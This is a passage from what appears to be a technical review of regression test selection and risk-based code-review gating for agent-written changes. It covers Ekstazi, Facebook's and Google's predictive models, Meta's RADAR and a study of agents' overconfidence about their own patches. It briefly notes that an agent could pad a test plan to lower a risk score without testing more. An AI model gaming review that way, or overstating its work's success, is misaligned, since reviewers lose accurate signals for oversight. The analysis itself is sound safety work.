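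Test selection is safe only if each test target lists every file its tests read. If a test reads a file that isn't listed, a change to that file won't trigger the test. Bazel can reduce this risk by running tests in a sandbox that contains only the listed files, so a test that needs an unlisted file fails straight away. The lists also need protection, because an author who can edit them can change which tests run.

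### What machine-checked proofs cover

Ekstazi saves time partly by not recording every use of a class. A test must create an object before using it, so recording the class at creation is enough. Shortcuts like this are easy to get slightly wrong. Mansky (2020) examined this one in *Verified collection-based regression test selection via an extended Jinja semantics*, using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

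*Regression Test Selection over JVM* (Mansky, 2026) sets out the definitions and theorems. It defines a selection rule as safe if every test skipped after a change has the same result on the new program as it had on the old one. The paper's rule skips a test if none of the classes used in the test's recorded run differ between the two versions. A class that exists in only one version counts as different.

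Mansky proves the rule safe for two ways of recording classes. The simple version records the classes involved at every step of a run, along with all the classes they inherit from. The faster version starts with a few standard classes and then records only at certain moments, such as when the program first prepares a class for use. Mansky proves the simple version safe directly, and the faster version safe by showing that it always ends up with the same set of classes.

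Another theorem shows that even if the rule skips a test many times in a row, the test's old record stays valid as long as no change touches a class listed in it. The rule can therefore skip a test for months, through hundreds of changes to the program, without the project having to rerun it just to refresh its record.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the Java virtual machine, the software that runs compiled Java code. In the model, a program can create objects, read and write their fields, call methods, add integers, make comparisons, jump and raise exceptions. It runs as a single thread, and each state leads to at most one next state. No instruction reads a file, checks the clock or contacts another computer, and every test starts from a fresh state. The model therefore assumes controlled regression testing, and the proofs don't cover a project whose tests break that condition.

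There are some smaller restrictions. The programs have to be well-formed, which includes passing the virtual machine's type checks. The theorem also compares the same test on two versions of a program, so a project must separately run any test that the change itself edits.

The proofs also don't cover the version of Ekstazi that people use. Mansky proved that a corrected, related algorithm is safe, but found that recording classes only where Ekstazi did was not enough to guarantee safety. The thesis gives a modified set of places that would fix the problem. A selection tool based on a sound idea can therefore still have a bug that breaks its safety guarantee.

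### Safety is relative to the tests that exist

Even a flawless tool under controlled conditions can only choose from the tests a project already has. Rothermel and Harrold treat choosing existing tests and finding where new ones are needed as separate problems, and SelectTests addresses only the first.

Suppose an agent adds a bulk discount to an online shop for orders of more than ten items, and no existing test orders more than three. SelectTests will detect the new condition in the checkout code and select every test that reaches it. Those tests may all pass without running the discount calculation, even if the agent has set the discount at 50% instead of 5%. The full suite would miss the error too, and a safe method is guaranteed only to find what the full suite would find.

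A safe method can select no tests at all. Rothermel and Harrold define inclusiveness as 100% whenever a suite has no modification-revealing tests, so selecting none of its tests is safe. This could happen often with agents' work, since existing tests ran none of the changed lines in most of the Python pull requests that Moran examined. For some of those changes, a precise and safe method would select few or no tests, and the project could accept the change at once without breaking the safety guarantee.

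If the project records which lines run during the selected tests, a fixed rule can at least detect the changed lines that no test ran and require a new test or a human review for them. This rule still doesn't depend on the agent's view of the risk. It is a weaker safeguard than the theorem because a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

The agent's own knowledge is most valuable when existing tests and code comparisons can't catch a mistake. An agent may know that the request was ambiguous and that it had to guess what the customer wanted. If it guessed wrong, its code may do exactly what the agent intended and pass every existing test. Comparing the old and new code won't reveal the misunderstanding, but an honest report from the agent could.

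## The case for a separate risk model

A project can check riskier changes more thoroughly without asking whoever wrote them how risky they are. It can train a model to predict risk from past changes and their outcomes, and put the team that runs the tests in charge of the model. That team has a record of which changes failed, and it has no change of its own waiting to be accepted.

A model can also skip more tests than a safe rule can, because it can leave out tests that could fail but are very unlikely to. The project then has to accept some missed failures.

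### Predictive test selection at Facebook

Much of the later work builds on a system at Facebook (now Meta), which Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues described in *Predictive Test Selection* (2018). Developers submitted tens of thousands of changes a week to the company's mobile code. Going by build dependencies, each change could affect around 10,000 tests, and almost 99.9% of those tests passed. (A "test" here is a group of tests that the build tool runs together.)

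For each pair of a change and a test, the model estimates how likely the test is to fail on that change. In terms of the decision rule p × m × L > c, it estimates p and m together, as the chance that the change has a fault this test would catch. The final version used six kinds of information:

- the types of file the change touches
- how often those files changed over the last 3, 14 and 56 days
- how often the test failed over the last 7, 14, 28 and 56 days
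- which project the test belongs to
- how many individual tests the group contains
- how many steps separate the test from the nearest changed file in the graph of build dependencies

The researchers also tried the number of changed files and the number of people who had worked on them, but dropped both because they made the selection worse. They did not use the author's confidence as an input.

The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, such as whether a test has failed in the past week. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees produce a score between 0 and 1.

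The system runs every test that meets either of two cutoffs. The score cutoff selects every test that scores above a set value, so a change that could break many tests gets more testing. The count cutoff selects a set number of top-ranked tests, even if their scores are low, so a change that looks harmless still gets some testing.

### How Facebook measured the selection

Machalica and colleagues define three measures, which they calculate over a whole set of changes:

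- Test recall is the share of all failing tests that the system selected.
- Change recall is the share of faulty changes for which it selected at least one failing test. A change counts as faulty if any of its dependent tests would fail.
- Selection rate is the number of selected tests divided by the number of tests that depend on the changed files.

A small example shows how these can differ:

| Change | Dependent tests | Selected tests | Failing tests | Failing tests selected |
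|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 500 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The selection rate is 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Test recall is 9 of 11, or 82%. Change recall is only 50%, because the system caught change A and missed change B. Change recall usually matters more for acceptance, since one failing test is enough to stop a change.

Facebook set its cutoffs to catch more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes, and it did so while running less than 33% of the dependent tests. This halved the number of machines needed compared with running every dependent test. The two tests the model ranked highest caught about 70% of faulty changes on their own.

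As with safe selection, these figures cover only faults that the existing tests can detect.

### The full runs behind the figures

Facebook could not have known how many failures it was missing if it had run only the selected tests, so it ran every dependent test on a random sample of changes. The sample included close to a quarter of all changes, but Facebook ran these tests at off-peak hours on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Developers never saw the results, which were used only to train and evaluate the model.

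Every week, Facebook trained a new model on about three months of these results and evaluated it on the most recent week. The new model replaced the old one only if it met set standards, such as catching 90% of failures with fewer than 30% of the tests. If it fell short, an engineer investigated. If coding agents started to break things in unfamiliar ways, full test runs on a random sample of changes would reveal the additional failures the model missed, and later models could be trained on them.

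A high average can still hide lower recall on agents' changes. Suppose agents write 5% of a project's faulty changes, and the system catches 90% of those and every other faulty change. Overall change recall is then 99.5%, even though one in ten of the agents' faulty changes gets through. To see this, the project would have to calculate recall for agents separately, which requires enough full runs on their changes.

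Unreliable tests can distort the figures too. Facebook retried each failing test up to ten times and counted it as a real failure only if it never passed. Tests that both failed and passed were about four times as common as real failures. When the researchers trained a model without separating these tests from real failures, it appeared to catch about 90% of failures with 15% of the tests, but it caught only about 70% of the real ones, so the project would have missed about three times as many as it expected.

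Facebook also had a later check. Every few hours, it ran all the tests on the latest shared version of the code, and it built releases of its mobile apps only from versions that had passed. If the model missed a failure that an existing test could detect, the failure could disrupt other developers for a few hours but could not reach users. Machalica and colleagues say the earlier tests were mainly meant to make developers more productive, not to reduce the risk of releasing faulty software.

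The later full run makes L, the loss from an escaped fault, much smaller than it would be if the selected tests were the last check. A project that copied the model but dropped the full run would take a much bigger risk at the same recall.

### Google and other recent systems

Google uses a similar approach and has also kept its full runs. It was already using machine learning to choose which tests to run before developers submitted a change. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google extended this to testing after submission. Google periodically runs every test that recent changes could affect, but a newly broken test can take one to two hours to show up. The new system adds smaller runs about every 20 minutes, using boosted trees to pick the tests most likely to have just broken.

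In an evaluation on three months of data, running 25% of the tests caught 85% of the changes that broke something. The median time to detect a breaking change fell from 107 minutes to 37. A random 25% of the tests caught 56%, so high change recall can come partly from running a lot of tests. About half of Google's breaking changes broke more than one test, which gave a random selection several chances to catch them.

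Kondareddy and colleagues warn that the model's scores are not probabilities, so they rank the tests and run as many from the top as the budget allows. The scores need to rank the tests well but don't need to be calibrated, which avoids one of the problems with comparing an agent's stated risk with a fixed threshold. The budget still has to be set separately, because a ranking doesn't determine how many tests to run.

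The choice of budget can greatly affect how many failures a model catches. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* describes a model that ranks the user-interface tests for a company's mobile app. In live use, running the top 15% of tests caught 95% of failures and cut the total time from 202 minutes to 36. Running the top 0.8% took 7 minutes but caught 26% of failures, although the same share had caught 60% in an evaluation on past data. The company normally uses the 0.8% setting, and a change that passes those tests can merge. It relies on full nightly runs to find the failures that the selection misses.

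All these models learn from earlier test failures, which many projects don't have on record. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) studied driving software at BMW, the code-quality product Teamscale, and the open-source version of the development platform GitLab. In its evaluation data, 39% of failing tests had no recorded earlier failure.

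Their alternative learns from which tests and code developers change together. If a developer edits a payment file and a payment test in the same commit, the model treats that test as relevant to that kind of change. The researchers scored each ranking by how early it put the failing tests, where 1 is roughly the best possible score and 0.5 is chance. The new method scored 0.86 to 0.91 on the three projects, and a model trained on failures scored 0.93 to 0.98. The difference was statistically significant only on GitLab.

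The new method was also less affected by wrong training labels. When the researchers reversed 10% of the labels, the failure-trained model got significantly worse on all three projects, while the new one got significantly worse only on Teamscale. The new method did poorly on broad tests that nobody edits. In the two BMW cases where it did worse than chance, the failing test covered a large part of the code and had not changed during the study. Tests like these matter for catching damage far from an agent's edit.

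### Predicting incidents instead of test failures

A project can use a model that predicts test failures to choose which tests to run, but not to decide which changes need a human reviewer. Meta uses a separate model for this, the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident in a live product.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score began. Meta used to stop nearly all changes during busy periods such as Black Friday, and wanted to let the safer ones through. Its first statistical model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a change, including its size, the number of files it touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and the author's experience.

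The researchers then fine-tuned language models on past changes, labelled by whether each had caused an incident. The table shows the share of incident-causing changes each approach would have caught by blocking the riskiest changes. The test set had 181,052 ordinary changes and 305 that caused incidents.

| Share of changes blocked | Caught by logistic regression | Caught by best language model |
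|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Blocking changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50%, so both models do much better than chance. But incidents are so rare that even a good model is usually wrong about the changes it flags. Out of 100,000 changes, about 200 cause an incident. The 10,000 with the highest risk scores include about 85 of these, so over 99% of the flagged changes are harmless, and the other 90,000 changes still include about 115 that cause incidents. A score like this can show where extra review would help most, but a change with a low score can still cause an incident.

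The risk score isn't fully independent of the author either, because the language model reads the title and test plan as well as the code. In the test plan, the author lists the commands used to test the change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the advice that Meta's review tool shows on a risky change. The test plan was two characters long, and the tool recommended writing a fuller one, making smaller changes and adding a second reviewer. Following this advice may well make a change safer, but an agent could also write a longer test plan without doing more testing, and the risk score might still fall.

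A deeper problem with using such a score to reduce review is that the training data mostly record what happened to reviewed changes, because Meta's changes normally went through human review before release. A low score therefore means that similar changes rarely caused incidents after review. Some of them may have been safe only because reviewers found the faults, and the score alone can't distinguish those from changes that were safe from the start.

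### How RADAR decides which changes skip human review

Meta now uses the score in RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

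RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, which are tools that make the same kind of edit across many files. Others come from RACER, an AI agent that works from "runbooks", prompts written in advance for a particular kind of task. The rest come from human authors, who may have used AI to write them. Each group has its own rules:

| Source | Usual risk threshold | Language-model review of each change | Record required |
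|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod that follows fixed rules | None | No | None, but people approve the codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses AI | Safest 20% | Yes | None over a set period |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or 50% if on an approved list | Yes | 60 days |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Yes | None, but the author must meet role and experience rules |

Each runbook needs its own 60-day record. In that time, it must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and landed (merged into the shared code) enough changes to make the record meaningful. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can land through RADAR each day, and permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents.

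An eligible change then has to pass several layers of checks, apart from the rule-following codemods, which skip the risk score and the language-model review:

1. Fixed exclusions remove open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, and anything that needs a special review.
2. The Diff Risk Score must be below the threshold for that source. Thresholds are percentiles, so "P20" admits only the safest 20% of changes.
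3. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as removing unused code or editing comments, and signs of risk, such as logic errors or security holes. It must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. Final checks that don't rely on a model's judgement must pass before the change lands. Automated changes also wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

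For human authors there are two levels of approval. A change that passes the main checks can land at once and get its human review afterward. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review. An author who has doubts can still ask for a reviewer, but being confident in a change doesn't reduce the checking it gets.

A percentile threshold avoids the need for calibrated probabilities, but it controls the share of changes that qualify, not how risky they are. If careless agent-written code made every change twice as risky, and Meta recalculated the percentiles on recent changes, the safest 20% would still qualify. Organizations within Meta can also adjust the thresholds, and one has set them so loosely for automated changes that it effectively relies on the language-model reviewer instead.

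A model's stated confidence therefore still helps determine how much checking a change gets. Unlike when the agent decides, that confidence comes from a reviewer that didn't write the change, and other rules can overrule it.

### What RADAR's low incident rate can show

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews a day. Its changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Their median time in review was 35% lower than that of changes reviewed by people.

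RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should cause incidents less often than other changes even if review makes no difference. The incident figure is therefore not strong evidence that lighter review is safe.

The earlier results for the Diff Risk Score give a rough idea of how much choosing safer changes could lower RADAR's incident rate. With the best language model, the half of changes it rated safer contained 11.5% of the incidents. If RADAR landed a small random share of that half, its incident rate would be about a quarter of the rate for other changes. If it landed the whole half, the figure would be about an eighth. Using the score to choose changes could therefore produce a fourfold to eightfold difference even if code review stayed the same.

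RADAR's other rules also select for safe changes. Its language-model reviewer favors formatting, comments and the removal of unused code, and Abreu and colleagues point out that a change that only adds comments can never cause an incident. Selection could plausibly explain the entire fiftyfold gap, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it does.

The same ratio could occur even if skipping human review increased incidents. Suppose other changes cause 200 incidents per 100,000 changes and RADAR's cause 4, which gives the reported one-fiftieth. If human review would have cut those 4 to 2, skipping it doubled the number of incidents, but if human review would have let 8 through, RADAR halved the number. The ratio is the same in both cases because it doesn't include a comparison with similar changes that people reviewed.

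The choice of denominator may also make the result look better than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including many that it didn't land. If all the incidents came from changes it did land, the incident rate per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, though still only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, so unmeasured differences could have influenced the results. The eligibility rules and the mix of changes also shifted as the system expanded. Incident counts can miss regressions that developers fix without declaring an incident, and revert counts may include reverts made only as precautions. Adams and colleagues say that their safety comparison is not a causal estimate, but they conclude in the abstract that such automation can reduce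 review bottlenecks "without compromising production safety", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports.

The same problem affects their finding about the risk threshold. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and 60.31% of eligible changes now get approval. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse, but they report only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole set of reviewed changes. Without separate figures from before and after the threshold was relaxed, readers can't tell whether the newly eligible changes led to more reverts or incidents.

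The best evidence that skipping review did little harm is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined every production incident, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that human review would not have caught any of them. If so, m was close to zero for these incidents, and skipping review did little harm to production safety. But this is a judgement by Meta's own staff about what a reviewer would have noticed, and it covers only faults serious enough to become incidents.

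Meta could test the question by sending a random share of the changes that qualify for RADAR to ordinary human review. Facebook's full runs similarly applied the thorough check to some changes that would normally have had the lighter one. Production incidents are so rare that comparing incident rates reliably would require a very large number of changes. Counting the faults that reviewers found in the sampled changes would give an answer sooner, since RADAR was about to let each of them through.

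## Where safe selection has missed failures

A learned model misses some failures by design, because the project decides how much risk to accept. Safe selection is supposed to miss none, and Rothermel and Harrold proved that it meets this goal under controlled regression testing. But tools that implement it have still skipped tests they should have run.

A miss could mean that the theorem is false, that a project broke one of its assumptions, or that the tool doesn't do what the theorem describes. A false theorem would undermine every rule based on it, but a project can find and fix the other problems one at a time.

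Most studies of these tools count every skipped test that a change could have affected, including tests that would have passed, so the counts are higher than the number of missed failures.

### Testing the tools with RTSCheck

Zhu, Legunsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Checking Regression Test Selection Tools*, built RTSCheck, a program that looks for bugs in test selection tools. It runs a tool on successive versions of a Java program and compares the results with a full test run and with other tools. The versions come from three sources:

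- Generated programs. RTSCheck writes small programs with random tests, then makes an edit such as copying a field or removing a parent class. This produced 31,104 cases.
- Known bugs. RTSCheck takes a real bug and its fix and reverses their order, so that the "change" introduces the bug. The tool should then select the test that exposes it. There were 152 usable cases, from three Java libraries.
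- Real histories. These were up to 20 successive versions of each of ten open-source projects.

Seven rules flag suspicious results. For example, if fewer tests newly fail with the tool than in a full run, the tool has probably skipped a test it needed. If it selects tests when nothing has changed, it is wasting time. If more tests fail with the tool than without it, the tool is interfering with the program.

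Zhu and colleagues checked three test-selection tools, Ekstazi, Clover and STARTS, against a set of rules. Clover records which methods each test uses, while STARTS works out the links between classes from the compiled code, without running the tests. The rules flagged more than 24,000 results. The researchers inspected 207 of them and found 27 bugs. Nine bugs made a tool skip tests it should have run, four made a tool run tests it didn't need to, and 14 stopped a tool from working properly with a program. Of the nine that caused skipped tests, seven affected only Clover, one affected only STARTS, and one affected all three.

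The true number is probably higher than nine, because the researchers left most of the flagged results uninspected and counted some skipped tests under the third heading, such as tests that Clover ignored even though a project's build file explicitly asked for them. RTSCheck also can't show that a tool has no gaps left. None of the 27 bugs matches the gap that Mansky found in Ekstazi's recording.

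However, eight of the nine bugs showed up only in generated programs, which contain unusual combinations of features. The inspected results from the reversed real bugs showed no missed tests. Some of these gaps may therefore rarely matter in ordinary work.

### Comparing tools with one another

Another way to find misses is to treat one tool's selection as correct and compare other tools with it. Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues (2016), in *An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution*, used Ekstazi as the reference. If E is the set of tests Ekstazi selects and T is the set another tool selects, the safety violation is

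|E \ T| / |E ∪ T|

The safety violation is the number of tests that only Ekstazi selected, divided by the number that either tool selected. For example, if Ekstazi selects ten tests and the other tool selects eight of those and two more, the safety violation is 2/12, or 17%.

The study compared Ekstazi, which records what tests use as they run, with two static techniques, which analyze code without running it. It covered 985 revisions of 22 Java projects. In 0.2% of revisions, the technique that tracked whole classes skipped a test that Ekstazi selected. The technique that tracked individual methods did so in 10.6% of revisions, so the more detailed analysis was less safe. It was also slower.

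*An empirical comparison of four Java-based regression test selection techniques*, by Shin, Ghosh and Vijayasarathy, compared the tools on multiple revisions of five open-source projects. The reference was HyRTS, which tracks both classes and methods, and a safety violation meant skipping tests that HyRTS selected. OpenClover had significantly worse violations than STARTS and Ekstazi, which did not differ from each other. OpenClover also selected the most tests of the four, so running more tests did not make it safer by this measure.

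The choice of reference matters a great deal here because if HyRTS wrongly skips a test that OpenClover runs, the comparison counts a needless test for OpenClover rather than a miss for HyRTS. There is some reason to think this happened. On average, the four tools' selections detected 8.75% fewer faults than the full suites. In a bachelor's thesis, *Reducing Testing Costs by Applying Regression Test Selection*, Dang (2023) attributes the loss to HyRTS and says that the other three tools caught as many planted faults as the full suites. If so, HyRTS alone would have detected about 35% fewer. Dang also describes HyRTS as the least safe of the four and the others as equally safe, which conflicts with Shin and colleagues' result for OpenClover. The study is therefore good evidence that the tools disagree, but weaker evidence about which is safest.

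### Links that appear only when a program runs

Reflection lets a program choose a class or method by name while running, so static analysis of the code may miss the dependency. Legunsen and colleagues found an example in Commons Math, a Java mathematics library. Some tests replaced "StepInterpolator" with "Integrator" in a class's name, then created an object of the class with that new name. When developers changed the parent of the integrator classes, both static methods skipped nine of these tests. Ekstazi selected them because it had recorded the classes they used in an earlier run.

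Static tools can close this gap, but they then save much less time. In *Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection*, Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues (2019) tried five repairs to STARTS on 1,173 versions of 24 projects. Without a repair, STARTS took 69.1% as long as running every test. The purely static repairs were safe in the experiments, but even the fastest took 85.8% as long, which cut the time saved by more than half. A repair that also used data from test runs took 75.8% as long, but it could still miss tests whose behavior depends on test order.

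Dependency injection, in which a framework decides which class to supply when the program starts, creates a similar problem. For example, a test might use a payment service that the framework picks from two classes according to a label in the code. If a developer moves the label to the other class, the test runs different code, even though it names neither class. *DIRTS Dependency Injection Aware Regression Test Selection* (2023) examined 228 commits (saved sets of edits) from nine Java projects that use dependency injection. STARTS clearly missed affected tests in seven of those commits, or 3.1%.

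Selection tools can also miss dependencies that pass through libraries. In the compile-testing project, a test reached the changed class only through a call into an outside library. Legunsen and colleagues' method-level tool, which normally leaves libraries out of its analysis, selected no tests, while Ekstazi selected two. Including libraries was generally too slow to be practical. On another project, one version of the analysis took 3.7 times as long as running every test when it left libraries out, and 813 times as long when it included them.

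Such links are common in Python because importing one part of a package also runs set-up code in the packages that contain it, and that code may import much more. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, measured the effect on 500 commits from ten projects. For their reference, they added probes to the changed functions, ran every test file, and recorded which files called those functions, rather than relying on another tool.

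They compared an existing tool, BabelRTS, with two of their own. EkstaP tracks whole files, as Ekstazi does, and includes the hidden imports. NameRTS links each name in the code to everything in the project with that name, then uses records of past runs to rule out unlikely links.

| Tool | Commits with no affected test file missed | Test files skipped |
|---|---|---|
| BabelRTS | 76.6% | 28.4% |
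| NameRTS | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| EkstaP | 100% | 7.4% |

BabelRTS did worst on the plotting library matplotlib, where it missed affected test files in 86% of commits. It treated the project's top folder as the source folder, but matplotlib keeps its source code in a folder called "lib". As a result, BabelRTS skipped 97.6% of the test files, which would have looked like its best result if judged only by time saved. Changes affected about 22% of the test files.

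EkstaP missed nothing but could skip very few tests, because the average test file imported 83% of the project's source files. NameRTS offers a much better trade-off, with misses in two of 500 commits. In one, an outside library called a function in the documentation tool Sphinx, and NameRTS did not find the call because it doesn't analyze libraries.

### Files and settings that tools don't track

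A test can depend on files that aren't code. RTSCheck found that tests in Graphhopper, a route-planning project, read text files from disk. Clover, Ekstazi and STARTS didn't track those files, so a change to one could break a test that none of the tools would select.

Shi, Zhao and Marinov (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration*, measured how often this could matter by tracing the files that tests opened in a set of Java projects. In one project, no commits changed a non-source file used by its tests. In the others, an average of 7.5% of commits did. Many of those changes would not have altered a test's result, but Ekstazi could not identify the ones that would.

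The researchers built a tool called GIBstazi to reduce this risk. When only source code changes, it uses Ekstazi to choose tests. If another kind of file changes, it runs every test in the affected modules, the larger units of a project's code. To avoid running all those tests whenever someone edited a README, they set it to ignore certain file types, including .txt.

That filter caused a miss in LanguageTool, a grammar checker whose tests rely heavily on .txt files. When a developer changed one of those files, GIBstazi did not select the test that failed. The fallback would have worked if the filter had not ignored the change. The general list of files to ignore was wrong for LanguageTool, which needed its own.

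### Records that no longer match the program

A tool that uses data from earlier runs also has to keep those data up to date. RTSCheck found that when a developer moved a class, Clover failed to update its record of which tests depended on it. Clover could then skip a test that the next change broke.

The tool can miss failures when it updates only part of its data, although Mansky's theorem shows that a record's age is not a problem in itself. Suppose a test uses class A, and a change makes A call class B. The tool selects the test, and running it should add B to the test's record. If the job stops before saving the new record but the tool still marks the new version as checked, the tool will not select the test when a later change introduces a fault in B.

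Shi, Zhao and Marinov saw a less harmful version of this in Apache Flink, a data-processing system. One job timed out before Ekstazi could save its data, so the next job compared the code with the version from two commits earlier and ran more tests than it needed to. If a tool saves its record together with the code version the record belongs to, a failed save will normally lead to too many tests rather than too few.

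### Tests whose results vary

Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, make selection look less safe than it is. If selection skips a flaky test that fails in a full run, the failure looks like one that selection missed, even though the change did not cause it.

Shi, Zhao and Marinov recorded 39 failures that their tools missed, and 38 of them were flaky. Skipping the tests behind those 38 failures saved developers from investigating false alarms.

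The figure of 38 out of 39 shows that most misses were harmless, but not how many real failures the tools caught. The study identified only five real failures, and the selected tests included four of them. In a replay of past builds, the full runs produced 67 new failures that could be examined. Only one was real, and all three tools selected it. The researchers identified the other four while following new builds for 20 days, and GIBstazi selected three of those.

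Failures are rare on a project's main branch because developers usually test changes before merging them, so the researchers also replayed 19 failed jobs from pull requests. Ekstazi missed none of the real failures. But with only 19 jobs, even if they were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

Varying test behavior can also cause real misses, because a tool may record a run that left out code the test sometimes uses. The other NameRTS miss happened this way, in the code checker Pylint. An earlier test had stored results in a shared cache, so two later test files didn't need to call a function. NameRTS therefore recorded no dependency on that function and skipped both files when a change affected code they could reach through it. NameRTS normally prevents this by running each test file in a separate process, but Pylint was incompatible with that setup.

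### The theorem, its assumptions and the tools

Many of these problems match assumptions that researchers stated long ago. *Regression Test Selection for Java Software* (Harrold, Jones and colleagues, 2001) adapted the graph method behind SelectTests to Java. The adapted method is safe only if the program doesn't use reflection on the classes being analyzed and outside libraries don't load those classes by name. It also needs controlled regression testing, which means that each test runs the same code every time on an unchanged program and the environment stays fixed.

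The table sorts the main examples by what went wrong.

| Missed tests | Broken assumption or fault in the tool |
|---|---|
| Commons Math, with static tools | Assumption: no reflection |
| Graphhopper, with all three tools | Assumption: the environment stays fixed |
| Pylint, with NameRTS | Assumption: a test always runs the same code |
| LanguageTool, with GIBstazi | Tool: wrong filter for the project |
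| matplotlib, with BabelRTS | Tool: looked for code in the wrong folder |
| Moved class, with Clover | Tool: failed to update its data |

None of these is a counterexample to the theorem, but "a fault in the tool" covers more than coding mistakes. Zhu and colleagues classed only two of their nine safety bugs as implementation errors and the other seven as limits of the technique. One of the seven was the Graphhopper problem, and the other six came from Clover's design, which does not track some ordinary Java features.

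In one of these cases, a test checked that a field inherited from a parent class had the value 10. A change gave the child class its own field with the same name and the value 11. The test now failed, but Clover did not select it. Clover's design omits a dependency that a safe method has to include, so the safety theorem never applied to it, and even a perfect implementation would miss this test.

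### What the record means for a fixed rule

These misses come from specific gaps, so similar changes can cause the same miss again until someone closes the gap. They are therefore easier to reproduce and fix than an occasional bad guess, but a gap that affects common changes can do a lot of damage in the meantime, as happened with matplotlib.

A project should therefore test any tool labeled "safe" on its own code. BabelRTS missed no affected test files in 50 commits to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, but a good result on one project is weak evidence about another. A project can use RTSCheck's method of reversing bug fixes, reintroducing each fixed bug as a change and checking that the tool selects the test that exposes it. If the tool succeeds on all 300 bugs in a representative sample, the project can be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of similar failures.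 The result would not cover kinds of change that are absent from the sample, such as the first edit to a new type of configuration file.

For those changes, the rule should default to running every test that might depend on the file. Regular full runs, like those at Facebook and Google, are another safeguard, and here they also refresh the tool's records. Clover already reruns every test after ten revisions, a behavior that RTSCheck initially flagged as a possible bug.

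## How well agents estimate the risk of their own changes

A fixed rule or a separate risk model can determine how thoroughly to check a change without the author's opinion of it. If the agent decides instead, its risk estimates must distinguish faulty changes from sound ones.

### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks need an average of 107 changed lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and the researchers asked for the probability of success at three stages:

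- Before the work, the estimator sees only the task and the code.
- During the work, it sees the log of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it sees the finished patch. An ordinary review prompt asks whether the patch is correct, and a bug-seeking prompt tells the estimator to look for problems first.

The estimator was a separate copy of the model that did the work. It could read files but not run code. The table shows the average estimates and the AUROC values, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

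| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after, bug-seeking review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
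| AUROC after, bug-seeking review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All the average estimates in the table are far too high. The AUROC values are low but much less certain, because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. An ordinary review would rank a good GPT patch above a faulty one about 58% of the time, but the interval runs from slightly worse than chance to moderately useful.

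Seeing the finished patch did not clearly improve the estimates. For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than ordinary review did afterward, though the differences were not significant. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the early estimate of the chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in outside software. After reading a plausible patch, the estimator raised this to 82%, but the patch failed.

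The estimates made during the work are the most direct test of the case for letting the agent decide, because the log includes failed edits and shows which files were never opened, while the diff leaves these out. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed, so the drop did not identify the attempts that would fail. At the last checkpoint, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.52 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance.

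### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

Bug-seeking review lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. For example, one patch that failed was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results in the library catalogue OpenLibrary. In ordinary review, the agent judged the patch a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. When it looked for bugs, it traced the output code, found that the code would still drop the identifier, and estimated 25%.

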